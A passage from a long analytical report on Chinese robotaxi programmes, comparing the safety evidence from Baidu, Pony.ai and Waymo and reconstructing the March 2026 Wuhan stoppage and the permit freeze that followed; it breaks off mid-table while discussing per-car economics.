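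Xpeng plans to leave most of that work to local partners. It would sell them the vehicle, software and technical services, and they would run the fleets and pay it a commission, according to Monika (2026), in *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou*. Its first partner is Amap, a Chinese mapping and ride-hailing app. Xpeng intends to offer the vehicle, software and services together to partners in 2027 and expand from 2028, starting abroad. Partners will want to know who rescues a car that gets stuck at night, and Xpeng can answer convincingly only if it has first handled such rescues in Guangzhou.

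### What Xpeng's first year shows

Xpeng went from announcing a robotaxi to holding a demonstration permit in 11 months, which is evidence that much of its Level 2 technology transfers to Level 4. But Xpeng had already spent years on driver assistance, and Guangzhou had a local law and experienced robotaxi companies before Xpeng applied. The specialists had neither advantage when they started.

Xpeng has mostly kept to its timetable. It promised pilot operations in 2026 and has begun them on a small scale. It also promised three models, but reports of its service describe only the one based on the GX. 爱范儿 reported that a purpose-built taxi, the YOYO-01, is due in 2027. In May the company aimed to remove the safety operator by "early 2027", but in August He said only "next year". He may have been speaking loosely, but the company's wording in the spring will be worth checking.

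Another difficulty is how fast the software changes. Xpeng went through 468 iterations of its new model between November and early March, or about four a day, according to the machine-written digest published with Caixin Global's *XPeng Wins Permit for Robotaxi Tests as CEO Sees Full Autonomy* (2026). Baidu requires 700,000 km of road testing for each new version. Testing all 468 iterations to that standard would take about 328 million km, not far short of the total distance Apollo Go's cars have driven autonomously.

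Nearly all of those iterations were presumably internal experiments that never reached customers, so Xpeng wouldn't have to test each one so thoroughly. Still, a carmaker can release improved driver assistance often because drivers catch many of the new mistakes, but for a driverless taxi it has to choose one version and test it at length without changing it.

Xpeng hasn't yet shown that its taxis can operate without an employee aboard. The most useful evidence would be the distance they drive that way, together with the number of crashes and requests for remote help per 1,000 km. Another few thousand rides with an employee in the passenger seat would mainly show that the booking system works. According to 黄, Xpeng eventually aims for Level 4 ability in the cars it sells to the public. That ability would be much easier to prove in a driverless taxi service in one city.

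### Momenta's two tracks

The Shenzhen permit that Momenta announced on 21 July 2026 covers only technical tests, so it is at an earlier stage than Xpeng's in Guangzhou, according to Tessier (2026) in *Robotaxis en Chine*. But Momenta's programme is more international. The company also tests in Shanghai, Suzhou and Wuxi, and abroad in Munich and Abu Dhabi, Gasgoo reported.

Momenta follows what it calls a "two-track" strategy, selling driver assistance to carmakers and using data from their customers' cars to develop robotaxis. Its R7 world model, launched in April, draws on more than 12 billion km of driving by production cars. That is about 30 times the autonomous distance Baidu has reported for Apollo Go, but Momenta's cars had a driver at the wheel, while most of Baidu's distance was covered without one.

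Gasgoo's report also includes a claim that R7 drives more safely than humans. The report gives no crash rate, comparison group or distance driven by driverless cars, so the claim is only advertising for now.

Momenta's partners include the carmaker Mercedes-Benz and three companies that could bring it passengers: Uber, the Southeast Asian ride-hailing company Grab, and SAIC Mobility, which belongs to the Chinese carmaker SAIC. Such partners can build the cars or find customers for Momenta, but they can't supply the permits it lacks. A partnership with Uber also doesn't show that anyone can book a Momenta taxi.

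### Changan and Geely

Changan holds a permit to test Level 4 robotaxis in Chongqing, according to Gasgoo. The permit is better evidence of its progress than the 2028 date that some news reports give for the start of its commercial service. That date comes from a conference speech in which Zhao Fei, Changan's general manager, forecast when Level 4 would enter commercial operation across the industry. He didn't name a city, a number of cars or a launch date for Changan.

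Geely is at an earlier stage. According to a Gasgoo headline, an engineering prototype of its purpose-built robotaxi, China's first, came off the line in October 2026. Engineers use such prototypes to find out what needs changing before production. Geely's programme will be easier to judge when a city allows the car on its roads and the company makes clear who developed its driving system.

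## Whether the cars are shown to be safer than human drivers

Xpeng and Momenta have driven too little distance without a driver to give a meaningful crash rate, so the Chinese evidence on safety comes from the robotaxi specialists. Baidu's taxis have driven far enough to show whether they injure fewer people than human drivers do, but Baidu hasn't published the crash counts. Waymo has published its distance and crashes, and its taxis are involved in far fewer injuries than human drivers in the same American cities. Because Waymo uses different software on different roads, its results can't show whether robotaxis in Wuhan or Shenzhen are safer than human drivers.

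### What a fair comparison needs

A company first has to choose a level of severity, such as any crash that injures somebody, and count every crash at or above that level. The human figure has to cover the same kinds of crashes, which is difficult because American rules require Waymo to report almost any contact that causes damage, whereas human drivers often report nothing. Waymo cites an official estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raises the human injury rate it uses for comparison to account for them.

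The comparison also depends on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Per million miles driven, that is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so it should compare its rate with the second figure. If it used the first, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would appear to crash about 75 percent more often than they do.

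The comparison should count only distance driven without a safety operator, because an operator prevents some crashes. The robotaxis and the human drivers should also be compared on similar roads at similar hours. In Waymo's data, human drivers are involved in 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. A robotaxi company could therefore halve its crash rate by moving from San Francisco to Los Angeles, without improving its software.

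Finally, outsiders need the crashes and distances themselves, so that they can repeat the calculation.

### How far is far enough

Suppose fatal events happen at random, at a rate of r per kilometre. The chance of seeing none in n kilometres is e^(−rn). The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

Baidu reported a driverless distance of more than 240 million km in its second-quarter results. If nobody had died in that distance, the rule of thumb used earlier for Baidu's road tests would put the upper limit on the death rate at 3 ÷ 240 million, or 1.25 deaths per 100 million km.

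The American rate in 2022 was about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, or 0.83 per 100 million km, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Even with no deaths in 240 million km, the upper limit on Baidu's death rate would be higher than that, so the record wouldn't show that its taxis were less deadly than American drivers. A fleet exactly as deadly as those drivers would average two deaths over that distance and would have about a one in seven chance of none. Baidu would need about 360 million driverless km without a death to bring the limit below the American rate, or about 570 million with one death.

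A Chinese death rate would be a better comparison and could change the answer, but no comparable figure per kilometre was available. If the rate were 2 deaths per 100 million km (an invented figure), 150 million km without a death would be enough to show that the cars were safer, and Baidu passed that distance long ago. Any national rate is also only a rough comparison for city taxis, because it includes motorways, lorries and country roads.

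Injury rates can show much sooner whether the cars are safer than human drivers, because injuries are more common. The last two rows of the table use Waymo's human benchmarks for American cities, converted to kilometres.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million km | Distance needed with no such event |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.83 | 360 million km |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 13 | 23 million km |
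| Crash with any injury | 234 | 1.3 million km |

No large fleet will drive millions of kilometres without any injury, so a company compares its number of crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. At the American city rate, human drivers would be involved in about 31 serious crashes over 240 million km. If Baidu's taxis had been involved in five, the difference would be far too large to be due to chance. Baidu has therefore driven far enough for a comparison, but it needs to publish its crash count, and someone needs to work out a human crash rate for the same Chinese streets. Ordinary taxis in those cities might be the best source for that rate, since their owners know how far they drive and their insurers have records of their crashes.

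### Baidu's accident and airbag claims

Baidu's best-known safety claim has become less specific as the distance has grown. Apollo's *Autonomous Driving*, a page on the website of Baidu's driving business, reported more than 90 million km with no major safety accident "that resulted in injury or death". At 200 million km, Fortune reported not "a single major casualty". Apollo Go claims over 330 million km without "a single major accident", and 杨 reported that by 390 million km the company was describing its safety record only as excellent. Translation may explain some of the differences, but none of these versions defines "major", so it is unclear whether a broken leg would count.

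The airbag claim is more useful because an airbag either goes off or doesn't. Baidu said in early 2026 that its cars averaged one airbag deployment per 12 million km, according to EVMagz, a trade site that attributed the figure to internal metrics. An earlier claim was one per 10.1 million km.

Baidu's *Announcement of the Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) gave a total of over 300 million km, of which over 190 million were driverless. At the claimed rate of one airbag deployment per 12 million km, the total implies about 25 crashes violent enough to set off an airbag, or about 16 if the claim covers only driverless driving. Baidu evidently doesn't regard any of them as a major accident.

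*Baidu and the Global Competition for Robotaxis* compared the older figure with Waymo's and found that Baidu's airbag deployment rate was less than half as high, but warned that an exact comparison was difficult. It is difficult because an airbag can go off in the taxi or in the car it hits. Waymo publishes both rates, and it is unclear which one Baidu's claim refers to. The table shows the average distance between deployments.

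| | Airbag in any vehicle in the crash | Airbag in the driver's or company's own vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers in Waymo's cities | 1.0 million km | 1.5 million km |
| Waymo | 5.5 million km | About 32 million km |
| Baidu, if it counts this way | 12 million km | 12 million km |

Baidu's taxis go about twice as far as Waymo's between airbag deployments if Baidu counts airbags in every vehicle involved in a crash, but less than half as far if it counts only those in its own taxis. Either way, Baidu's figure is much better than the one for human drivers in the US, which is encouraging. But human drivers in Wuhan may set off airbags less often than those in San Francisco, for example because traffic in Wuhan is slower.

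Airbag deployments are also a poor measure of harm to people outside the car. Hitting a pedestrian usually doesn't slow a car sharply enough to set off its airbags, so a taxi could seriously injure one without affecting this statistic. This is a large omission because the streets are full of electric bicycles.

Apollo Go is more cautious when it addresses passengers. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) reports that the risk notice in Apollo Go's booking app, updated on 18 August 2026, describes the technology as still being tested and validated. In the notice, the company also says it can't guarantee there will be no harmful consequences. Lawyers write such notices to limit liability, so the notice isn't evidence of a high crash rate.

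### What a cheaper insurance policy shows

Insurance premiums offer a different kind of evidence. In its third-quarter results, Pony.ai reported that the premium for each seventh-generation robotaxi fell by 19 percent on renewal. It is now about 40 percent of the premium for a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50 percent in 2025.

An insurer's price is better evidence than a slogan, because the insurer loses money if it underestimates a fleet's claims and it can see claims that the public can't. The lower premium suggests that the insurer expects a Pony.ai taxi to cost it considerably less per year than an ordinary taxi.

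But the comparison is per car, and a taxi that drives less will have fewer crashes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ordinary taxi costs 10,000 yuan a year to insure and drives 120,000 km, while a robotaxi costs 4,000 yuan and drives 60,000 km. The robotaxi's premium is 60 percent lower per car but only 20 percent lower per kilometre. If the robotaxi drives further than the ordinary taxi, its advantage is larger per kilometre than per car.

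The price also depends on what the policy covers. A robotaxi has no driver to insure against injury, and its owner might accept a larger excess or pay for small repairs itself. Liability cover pays mainly when the insured car is at fault, so a robotaxi that other drivers often hit from behind could still be cheap to insure. An insurer may also offer a low price to win a growing customer.

The fall from 50 to 40 percent needn't mean that the cars became safer either. Insurers with little data on a new customer usually blend its own claims with the average for similar customers, and give its own claims more weight as they accumulate. Actuaries call this credibility weighting, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies it to robotaxis whose operating conditions change. In a simple version, the price is

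premium = Z × own claims cost + (1 − Z) × average taxi's claims cost

where Z is the weight given to the customer's own record. Take an extreme case in which the robotaxis have no claims at all. With Z at 0.5, the premium is 50 percent of an ordinary taxi's, and with Z at 0.6 it is 40 percent. The premium has fallen by a fifth, although the claims record is exactly as good as before. The insurer has simply become more confident in it.

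Comparing insurance claims per kilometre would avoid most of these problems. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on such a study, covering 25.3 million driverless miles in four cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* reports that property damage claims were 88 percent less frequent than for human drivers, and injury claims 92 percent less frequent. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. Pony.ai's insurer could do the same calculation.

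### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's latest analysis covers 271.3 million miles (437 million km) that its taxis drove without a human driver through June 2026. It compares the taxis with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and gives more weight to human crashes in the areas where the taxis drive most.

Compared with human drivers, Waymo's taxis were in 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95 percent fewer that seriously injured or killed someone. They had about three of these serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The table breaks down the injury crashes by type.

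| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hits the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Follow-on from an earlier crash | 55 | 23 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these include other drivers running into its taxis. Better software can avoid some of them by braking earlier and more gently, but it can't control the car behind.

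The latest peer-reviewed comparison, a Waymo study by Kusano and colleagues published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers a shorter distance, 56.7 million driverless miles, and sorts the crashes into 11 types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at junctions. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* puts that reduction at 96 percent, with 92 percent fewer crashes involving pedestrians and 85 percent fewer involving suspected serious injuries. The results have barely changed while the distance has grown almost fivefold, so early luck is unlikely to explain them.

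Waymo does this analysis itself and has an interest in the result. But it has to report its crashes to the American road safety regulator. It also publishes the distance driven in each small area and files that link each crash to the regulator's record, so a sceptic can redo the comparison with different assumptions.

A robotaxi carries no driver and is sometimes empty, so fewer people are there to be hurt. This probably explains a little of the reduction in injuries. It can't explain the similar fall in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard.

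More seriously, the comparison excludes motorways, and Waymo can't yet adjust it for the time of day. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. The study also covers only five areas, while by July 2026 the public could use Waymo in more than ten cities.

The human drivers in the comparison include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo's taxis are safer than that mix of drivers, which is the relevant comparison for the number of people hurt on the roads. China's mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4 is stricter because it compares the car with a qualified and attentive driver. No one knows how far such people drive or how often they crash, so a Chinese manufacturer couldn't prove that it meets the standard merely by using Waymo's method.

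Deaths are still too rare to test separately, even after 437 million km. As a partial substitute, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver, but these results depend on how realistic the simulation is. In *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) argued in January that the case was unproven and that there are better ways to prevent fatal crashes. The first claim still holds for deaths, but the evidence on injuries in Waymo's five areas is now strong enough to reject it.

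The Chinese companies' published evidence is much thinner.

| | Baidu | Pony.ai | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest driverless distance | Over 240 million km, mid-2026 | 3.9 million km, 2024 | 437 million km, June 2026 |
| Main safety measure | Airbag deployments; "major" accidents | Insurance premium per car | Crashes by severity and type |
| Human comparison | None given with the claims | Taxis with human drivers | Drivers in the same parts of the same cities |
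| Can outsiders repeat the calculation? | No | No | Yes |

### What the authorities know

Chinese officials should already have much of the missing information. Some cities require the crash reports described earlier, and operators must show how far their cars have driven before they can get the next permit. A city transport department could therefore estimate an injury rate for each operator.

Outsiders can't do the same calculation, because news reports of MIIT's national testing total gave no crash count and police notices cover only prominent incidents, such as the Wuhan stoppage.

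Crash reports would help even without figures for distance driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses the reports that every American operator has to file and compares the mix of crash types with that of human drivers. If junction crashes make up a much smaller share for robotaxis, for instance, the cars are probably relatively good at junctions. The paper acknowledges that this method can't show whether the cars crash less often overall, but the method works for companies that don't disclose how far their cars have driven. It needs a complete set of reports, which nobody publishes in China.

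### The known crashes

The most serious of the Chinese robotaxi crashes described here happened in Zhuzhou, a city in Hunan province. Hello, a company best known for shared bicycles, began a trial robotaxi service there in August 2025. In November one of its cars was in a collision and didn't stop immediately, FintecDaily reported.

On 6 December a Hello robotaxi hit two people near a pedestrian crossing, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI systems. One was trapped under the car until bystanders and police lifted it, and both went to hospital. The city suspended the service, which remains suspended according to the database's summary. Police collected evidence from the company and commissioned technical tests of the car, but the summary does not include the results, so the cause remains unclear.

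The database lists Hello as the operator and Baidu as a developer of the system. If that is right, the crash shows another gap in Baidu's safety claims. Those claims cover Apollo Go's own fleet, so they could leave out a crash involving Baidu's technology in a partner's taxi.

Apollo Go's own cars have had less serious accidents. On 7 July 2024, one hit a pedestrian in Wuhan as it moved off at a green light. The pedestrian, who was reportedly crossing against a red light, had minor injuries. In 2025, an Apollo Go taxi with a passenger aboard fell into a construction pit in Chongqing. News reports said the passenger was unhurt. Missing a pit is particularly worrying because roadworks are common and a driverless car has no driver to notice the barriers.

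The AI Incident Database's page on Baidu lists only the Zhuzhou crash, the Wuhan collision and the Wuhan stoppage, and omits the pit accident. Baidu's own airbag figure implies between 16 and 25 fairly violent crashes by February 2026, so the public list must be missing most of them. Dividing the listed crashes by the distance Baidu's cars have driven would give a misleadingly low rate, because the count depends mainly on how often journalists learn of crashes.

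Lists of incidents can also make a company look less safe than it is. In March 2026, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that Waymo's taxis had hit a child in Santa Monica, repeatedly passed school buses illegally in Austin and blocked an ambulance for two minutes. The same article gave Waymo's figure of 92 percent fewer serious injuries than human drivers. Both can be true, because a fleet that drives more than 4 million miles a week will have bad incidents even if each mile is much safer. Waymo also has to report minor bumps. In 41 percent of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Ranking companies by the number of incidents listed would therefore put the one that discloses the most at the bottom.

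Individual crashes are more useful for finding particular faults. In Zhuzhou, investigators could establish when the car first detected the two people, when it began to brake, and whether it detected that someone was underneath. The last question is especially important for a driverless taxi, because a car that doesn't detect a collision may drive on.

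## The Wuhan stoppage and the permit freeze

On the night of 31 March 2026, about 100 of Apollo Go's taxis in Wuhan stopped on the road and stayed there, some in the fast lanes of elevated expressways. Police reported no injuries, so the incident would barely affect a crash rate. But Apollo Go lost its largest Chinese market for months and, according to press reports, regulators halted new permits for every robotaxi company in the country.

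### Two hours on the ring road

Police received the first calls at 8:57 pm, according to *Wuhan police rescue passengers stranded in robotaxis* (Liu and Chen, 2026). Robotaxis had stopped on Wuhan's second and third ring roads, which are partly elevated and have no traffic lights. Newswav reported that one driver's dashcam recorded at least 16 stopped cars in 90 minutes, and that the driver had to brake hard or change lanes at the last moment to avoid a collision.

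A few passengers noticed trouble before the final stop. A student riding with two friends said their taxi halted at least four times, and another passenger said the car was already hesitating as it set off. These reports would fit a connection that was intermittent before it failed, although two accounts aren't much evidence.

Getting help depended partly on luck. The accounts in the table come from Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026), Wired's *Robotaxi Outage in China Leaves Passengers Stranded on Highways*, and a passenger interview that FintecDaily quoted.

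| Passenger | Calling for help | Getting out |
|---|---|---|
| Lu Guanggu, on the elevated Third Ring Road (Wang) | Hotline unanswered; after about 30 minutes, a recorded message about a "network issue" | The car left the main carriageway once the SOS system responded; the trip took nearly two hours |
| "Luka", on an expressway (Insurance Journal) | Got through after more than a dozen calls in 30 minutes; staff asked him to stay in the car | After an hour he called the police, who found someone to drive the car to safety |
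| Unnamed, just after a corner (FintecDaily) | The screen promised staff in 5 minutes; nobody came in 10, but the SOS button then worked within seconds | Opened the door and walked away |
| A woman posting on social media (Wired) | The SOS button showed as unavailable | Forced the door open |

The student waited half an hour to reach customer service, and help never came, according to Tech Brew (2026). Another passenger needed more than 20 calls, 凤凰网科技 reported. Gizmodo quotes a Mr Lu, who called the SOS button "completely useless" and waited until about 11 pm for police and Apollo Go staff. He may be the same man as in the table, but if so, his two accounts of the button don't match.

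News reports also disagree about the number of cars. The written police notice is the most reliable source for what it covers, but Liu and Chen found no official count of vehicles or passengers in it or anywhere else. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) attributes the figure of at least 100 to a traffic officer in a video by the news outlet The Paper. AP attributes "more than 100" to the police statement, probably by mistake. 凤凰网 later put the total at 80 to 100 without naming a source. The weakest figure is "hundreds", which ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) took from social media. "About 100" is a reasonable but unofficial estimate.

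The same officer said that the doors could open and that some passengers stayed inside because of the traffic. Lu and the passenger who walked away agree that the doors could open. But one woman had to force hers, and Spooky (2026) claims in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* that some people couldn't open their doors at all. Most doors probably worked, but getting out in the middle lane of a ring road would have been dangerous.

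TechNode (2026) reported multiple rear-end collisions, and Wang saw online videos of some, but nobody has published a count. Police and Apollo Go staff went from car to car to get passengers out, and finished by the early hours of 1 April.

### What is known about the cause

The usual explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud and each carried out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, in this case stopping where it was. This may well be right, but neither Baidu nor the police have confirmed all of it.

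| Explanation | Who gave it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| A system failure | Wuhan police | Official, but only a first finding |
| A network fault | Apollo Go's customer service and the recorded message | From the company, but not a formal statement |
| A break in communication between the cars and the backend | Zhu Xichan of Tongji University | An expert's inference |
| A safety self-check that made the cars stop | Industry insiders speaking to The Paper | Unnamed sources |
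| Lost contact triggered the minimal-risk manoeuvre | 凤凰网 | Stated as fact, with no source |

ChinaEVHome credited the "minimal risk" explanation to the authorities, but the police notice, as Liu and Chen describe it, contains nothing of the kind.

The passengers' accounts give the explanation some support. Lu's car drove itself off the carriageway after the SOS system responded, and somebody drove Luka's car away. The steering, brakes and motor still worked in at least those two cars, which suggests a communications fault rather than a mechanical one.

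It's harder to explain why the cars stopped in traffic lanes, since a car that only receives remote advice can keep driving for a while without it. Either Apollo Go's cars depended on the cloud for something more basic, which would be a weakness in the design of the driving system, or Baidu had programmed them to stop soon after losing the connection, which would be a choice about risk and much easier to change.

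It is also unclear why only part of the fleet stopped. Apollo Go had over 1,000 vehicles in Wuhan in late 2024, according to the machine-written digest published with Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). If the fleet was still that large, roughly nine in ten cars did not stop in the road. Some of those would have been parked or charging. The others may have used a different server, mobile network or software version, and knowing which would help to identify the fault.

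### A safe stop, a hundred times over

When one faulty car stops in its lane, a crew can clear the road in half an hour. Engineers who assess in-lane stops often start with single failures. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance of stopping on a given day. If the failures are independent, there will be about one stopped car a day on average, and 100 at once will essentially never happen. But cars that share a cloud, map or software update can fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the reliability of each car does not protect against it.

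The danger then grows faster than the number of cars, because they all need rescuing at the same time. In this example, with invented numbers, the operator has 20 crews, each crew needs half an hour per car, including travel, and a stopped car has a 2 percent chance of causing a collision for each hour it stays in the lane.

| | 1 car stops | 100 cars stop |
|---|---|---|
| Cars per crew | 1 | 5 |
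| Average time in the lane | 0.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Longest time in the lane | 0.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Expected collisions | 0.01 | 3 |

A hundred times as many cars produce 300 times as many collisions. The real figure could be higher, since crews have to get through the traffic jams the taxis have caused. But jams also slow traffic, so collisions should be less violent, which may partly explain why nobody in Wuhan was injured.

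Passengers in a car that stops on an elevated road have no safe place to go. They can stay in the car while lorries pass on both sides, or get out and walk among them. Zhu told Jiemian News that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. Where there is no hard shoulder, the nearest safe place might be the next exit. At 40 km/h, a car would reach an exit 1.5 km away in two and a quarter minutes. A car able to drive for a few minutes on its own sensors and a stored map could therefore leave the expressway instead of blocking it, with only a delay for its passengers.

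### San Francisco, and earlier warnings

Reporters compared Wuhan with San Francisco, where a power cut in December 2025 put traffic lights out and many of Waymo's taxis stopped in the streets. Both were common-cause failures, and in both the cars' cautious responses caused a jam. But the San Francisco fault arose outside Waymo and also affected human drivers, who had to work out what to do at junctions without working lights. In Wuhan the rest of the traffic was moving normally, which made a stationary taxi more dangerous.

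An older San Francisco case is closer to the reported mechanism. *When Self-Driving Cars Won’t Drive* reports that nearly 60 driverless cars belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, lost contact with the company's servers on 28 June 2022. This was one of at least four such losses in about two months. The industry had therefore known about this kind of failure for almost four years before the Wuhan stoppage.

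Apollo Go had earlier, smaller problems in Wuhan too. FintecDaily reported that several of its cars stalled there in July 2024 and caused a jam, and that a map fault interrupted operations the following month.

### From one city's suspension to a national freeze

Apollo Go's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan. Earlier, one staff member had told Jiemian News that service had resumed, while another had claimed to know nothing of a widespread fault, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*.

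On 14 April, officials from MIIT and the ministries of public security and transport met to discuss road tests and pilot services. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that they told local authorities to carry out full self-assessments "in light of recent safety incidents" and correct any problems they found. CGTN's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) described the effort as a nationwide campaign of self-inspection. This was a serious response, but it relied on cities to examine programmes they had approved and often promoted.

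The freeze on permits is less certain than the inspections. Bloomberg reported it on 29 April, citing unnamed people, in a story The Star reprinted as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). According to the report, companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new pilots or enter more cities. Reuters could not verify this, and the three ministries did not immediately respond to its questions. The freeze is believable because 虎嗅网, citing Caixin, later reported that several robotaxi companies expanded more slowly after the inspections began. However, it is unclear when the freeze started, and Pony.ai received its fare-charging permit in Guangzhou that same month.

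Permits were available again by 23 July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). Momenta had announced its Shenzhen test permit two days earlier, and Xpeng got one in Guangzhou in August. The freeze probably lasted about three months. Pony.ai, WeRide and the others had to wait because of a fault in a competitor's fleet, so an investor in any of these companies is also exposed to a serious failure at the others.

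The work on new rules began before the stoppage. MIIT had already published a draft of the mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4 in February, though the stoppage may have affected the wording on lost connections. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, claims that the stoppage led the authorities to propose the draft traffic law, but the timing alone doesn't show that.

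### A partial and confusing return

Apollo Go resumed service in some other cities before Wuhan. By 26 June it was operating normally in Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen but not in Nanjing, Hefei, Ezhou or Jiaxing, according to *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026). In Wuhan, residents found rows of the taxis under covers in a car park. The app still listed the city as open and accepted ride requests, but then showed that no car was free. A city's listing in an app is therefore weak evidence that the service is running there.

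In early August, people could again call a car in three outer districts: the economic development zone, Caidian and Hanyang. FintecDaily reported that the service ran on fairly simple suburban roads. It said users in the development zone completed trips, while in Caidian the app accepted requests but no car came for a long time.

The most recent official account, from November, is more cautious. Wuhan authorities told residents that Apollo Go was testing on roads in the development zone to prepare for a phased return of its commercial pilot, 虎嗅网 reported. The August rides may have been part of those tests, or the service may have shrunk again. Either way, Apollo Go had not returned to normal in Wuhan by late November, and Baidu did not mention the city when it described its robotaxi progress in its third-quarter results.

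On 2 April, an official at the city's transport bureau promised to publish the findings of the investigation and the corrections Baidu made. Eight months later, no report seems to have appeared. Baidu had not explained the cause or its fixes by early September, according to FintecDaily, and no later explanation is known.

### What to ask of any fleet

A city or a robotaxi buyer can ask for the disconnection test suggested earlier without waiting for the national standard. The test should include an elevated road as well as side streets, and the engineers monitoring the cars shouldn't know when it will happen.

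An assessment should also check whether one fault can affect every car. Operators can limit the damage by dividing a fleet between separate servers and mobile networks, and by giving a software update to 5 percent of the cars before the rest. They can also plan a staged shutdown, in which cars near a kerb stop immediately and cars on fast roads continue to an exit. These instructions have to be stored in the car beforehand. A taxi that has lost its connection can't detect whether a hundred others have lost theirs too, so its response has to be acceptable in both cases.

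Shanghai requires staff to reach a stuck car within 15 minutes, which is easy when only one car is stuck. With the 20 crews in the example above, 80 of 100 passengers would still be waiting after 15 minutes. An operator should publish how many people it can send out at nine in the evening and how many of them can drive the cars manually, since Luka's taxi was driven off the expressway manually.

Passengers need more than a door that opens. The emergency button should work when the driving system's connection doesn't, for example by placing an ordinary phone call over another network. If both use the same link, a single fault stops the car and cuts off the passenger. 王 reported that Apollo Go has since put cards in its cars showing the emergency door release and the escape hammer. The cards will help if a door jams, but a passenger stopped in the fast lane also needs someone to answer the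 call and decide whether they should get out, preferably after the police have closed the lane.

Finally, the operator or the city should publish a report after any mass stoppage, stating how many cars stopped, how long each was in the road, the cause, any collisions and the changes made. Other companies could then check their own fleets for the same fault. Passengers in Wuhan have had only the risk notice that Apollo Go updated in August. It lists network faults, lost communications, hacking and power cuts as known risks, and anyone who books a ride accepts these risks.

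## Whether robotaxis pay for themselves

A robotaxi pays for itself only if it carries enough passengers to cover its costs, including the value it loses while idle. Apollo Go's taxis, for example, lost value while they sat in a Wuhan car park and earned no fares. Pony.ai and WeRide both say that their cars in some Chinese cities now break even, which they call positive unit economics. That measure leaves out most of what the companies spend, and both still lose a lot of money.

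### What break-even per car includes

A car breaks even when

net fares = depreciation + charging + cleaning + insurance + remote staff + maintenance

Net fares are what passengers pay after discounts and refunds. Depreciation spreads the price of the car over its working life. Leo Wang, Pony AI's finance chief, also listed ground support, parking and network costs in the company's *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025).

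虎嗅网 reports that the calculation excludes the costs of head-office research, starting up in new cities and expanding abroad. Leaving these out is reasonable when deciding whether to add another car in Guangzhou, because the software already exists and the company already operates there. But any calculation of whether the company as a whole makes money has to include them.

### A day's account for one car

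Wang said that Pony.ai's seventh-generation cars had broken even across Guangzhou, with each car averaging 23 orders and 299 yuan in net fares per day, or 13 yuan an order. According to a footnote in the results (Pony AI, 2025), the averages cover two weeks in November 2025. This was soon after the cars' commercial launch, and some passengers may have been trying them out of curiosity.

Shenzhen followed in February 2026, with 338 yuan from 23 orders, according to Pony AI's *2025年第四季度及全年财报会议实录* (2026). The figure reached a record 394 yuan from 25 orders in March. Caixin's *Pony AI Achieves Per-Vehicle Profit Milestone in Two Cities* (2026) called the result a breakthrough for the sector. But February included the Spring Festival, when demand was strong around Shenzhen's transport hubs, according to James Peng, so a full-year figure would be more convincing.

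Pony.ai has listed its types of cost but not the amounts, so the figures below are illustrative. They are based on 200 km of driving a day and the price announced for the 2027 car, although the cars on the road in 2025 probably cost more. The smaller amounts are guesses, chosen so that the car just breaks even, as Pony.ai says it does.

| Guangzhou, one car, one day | Yuan | Basis |
|---|---|---|
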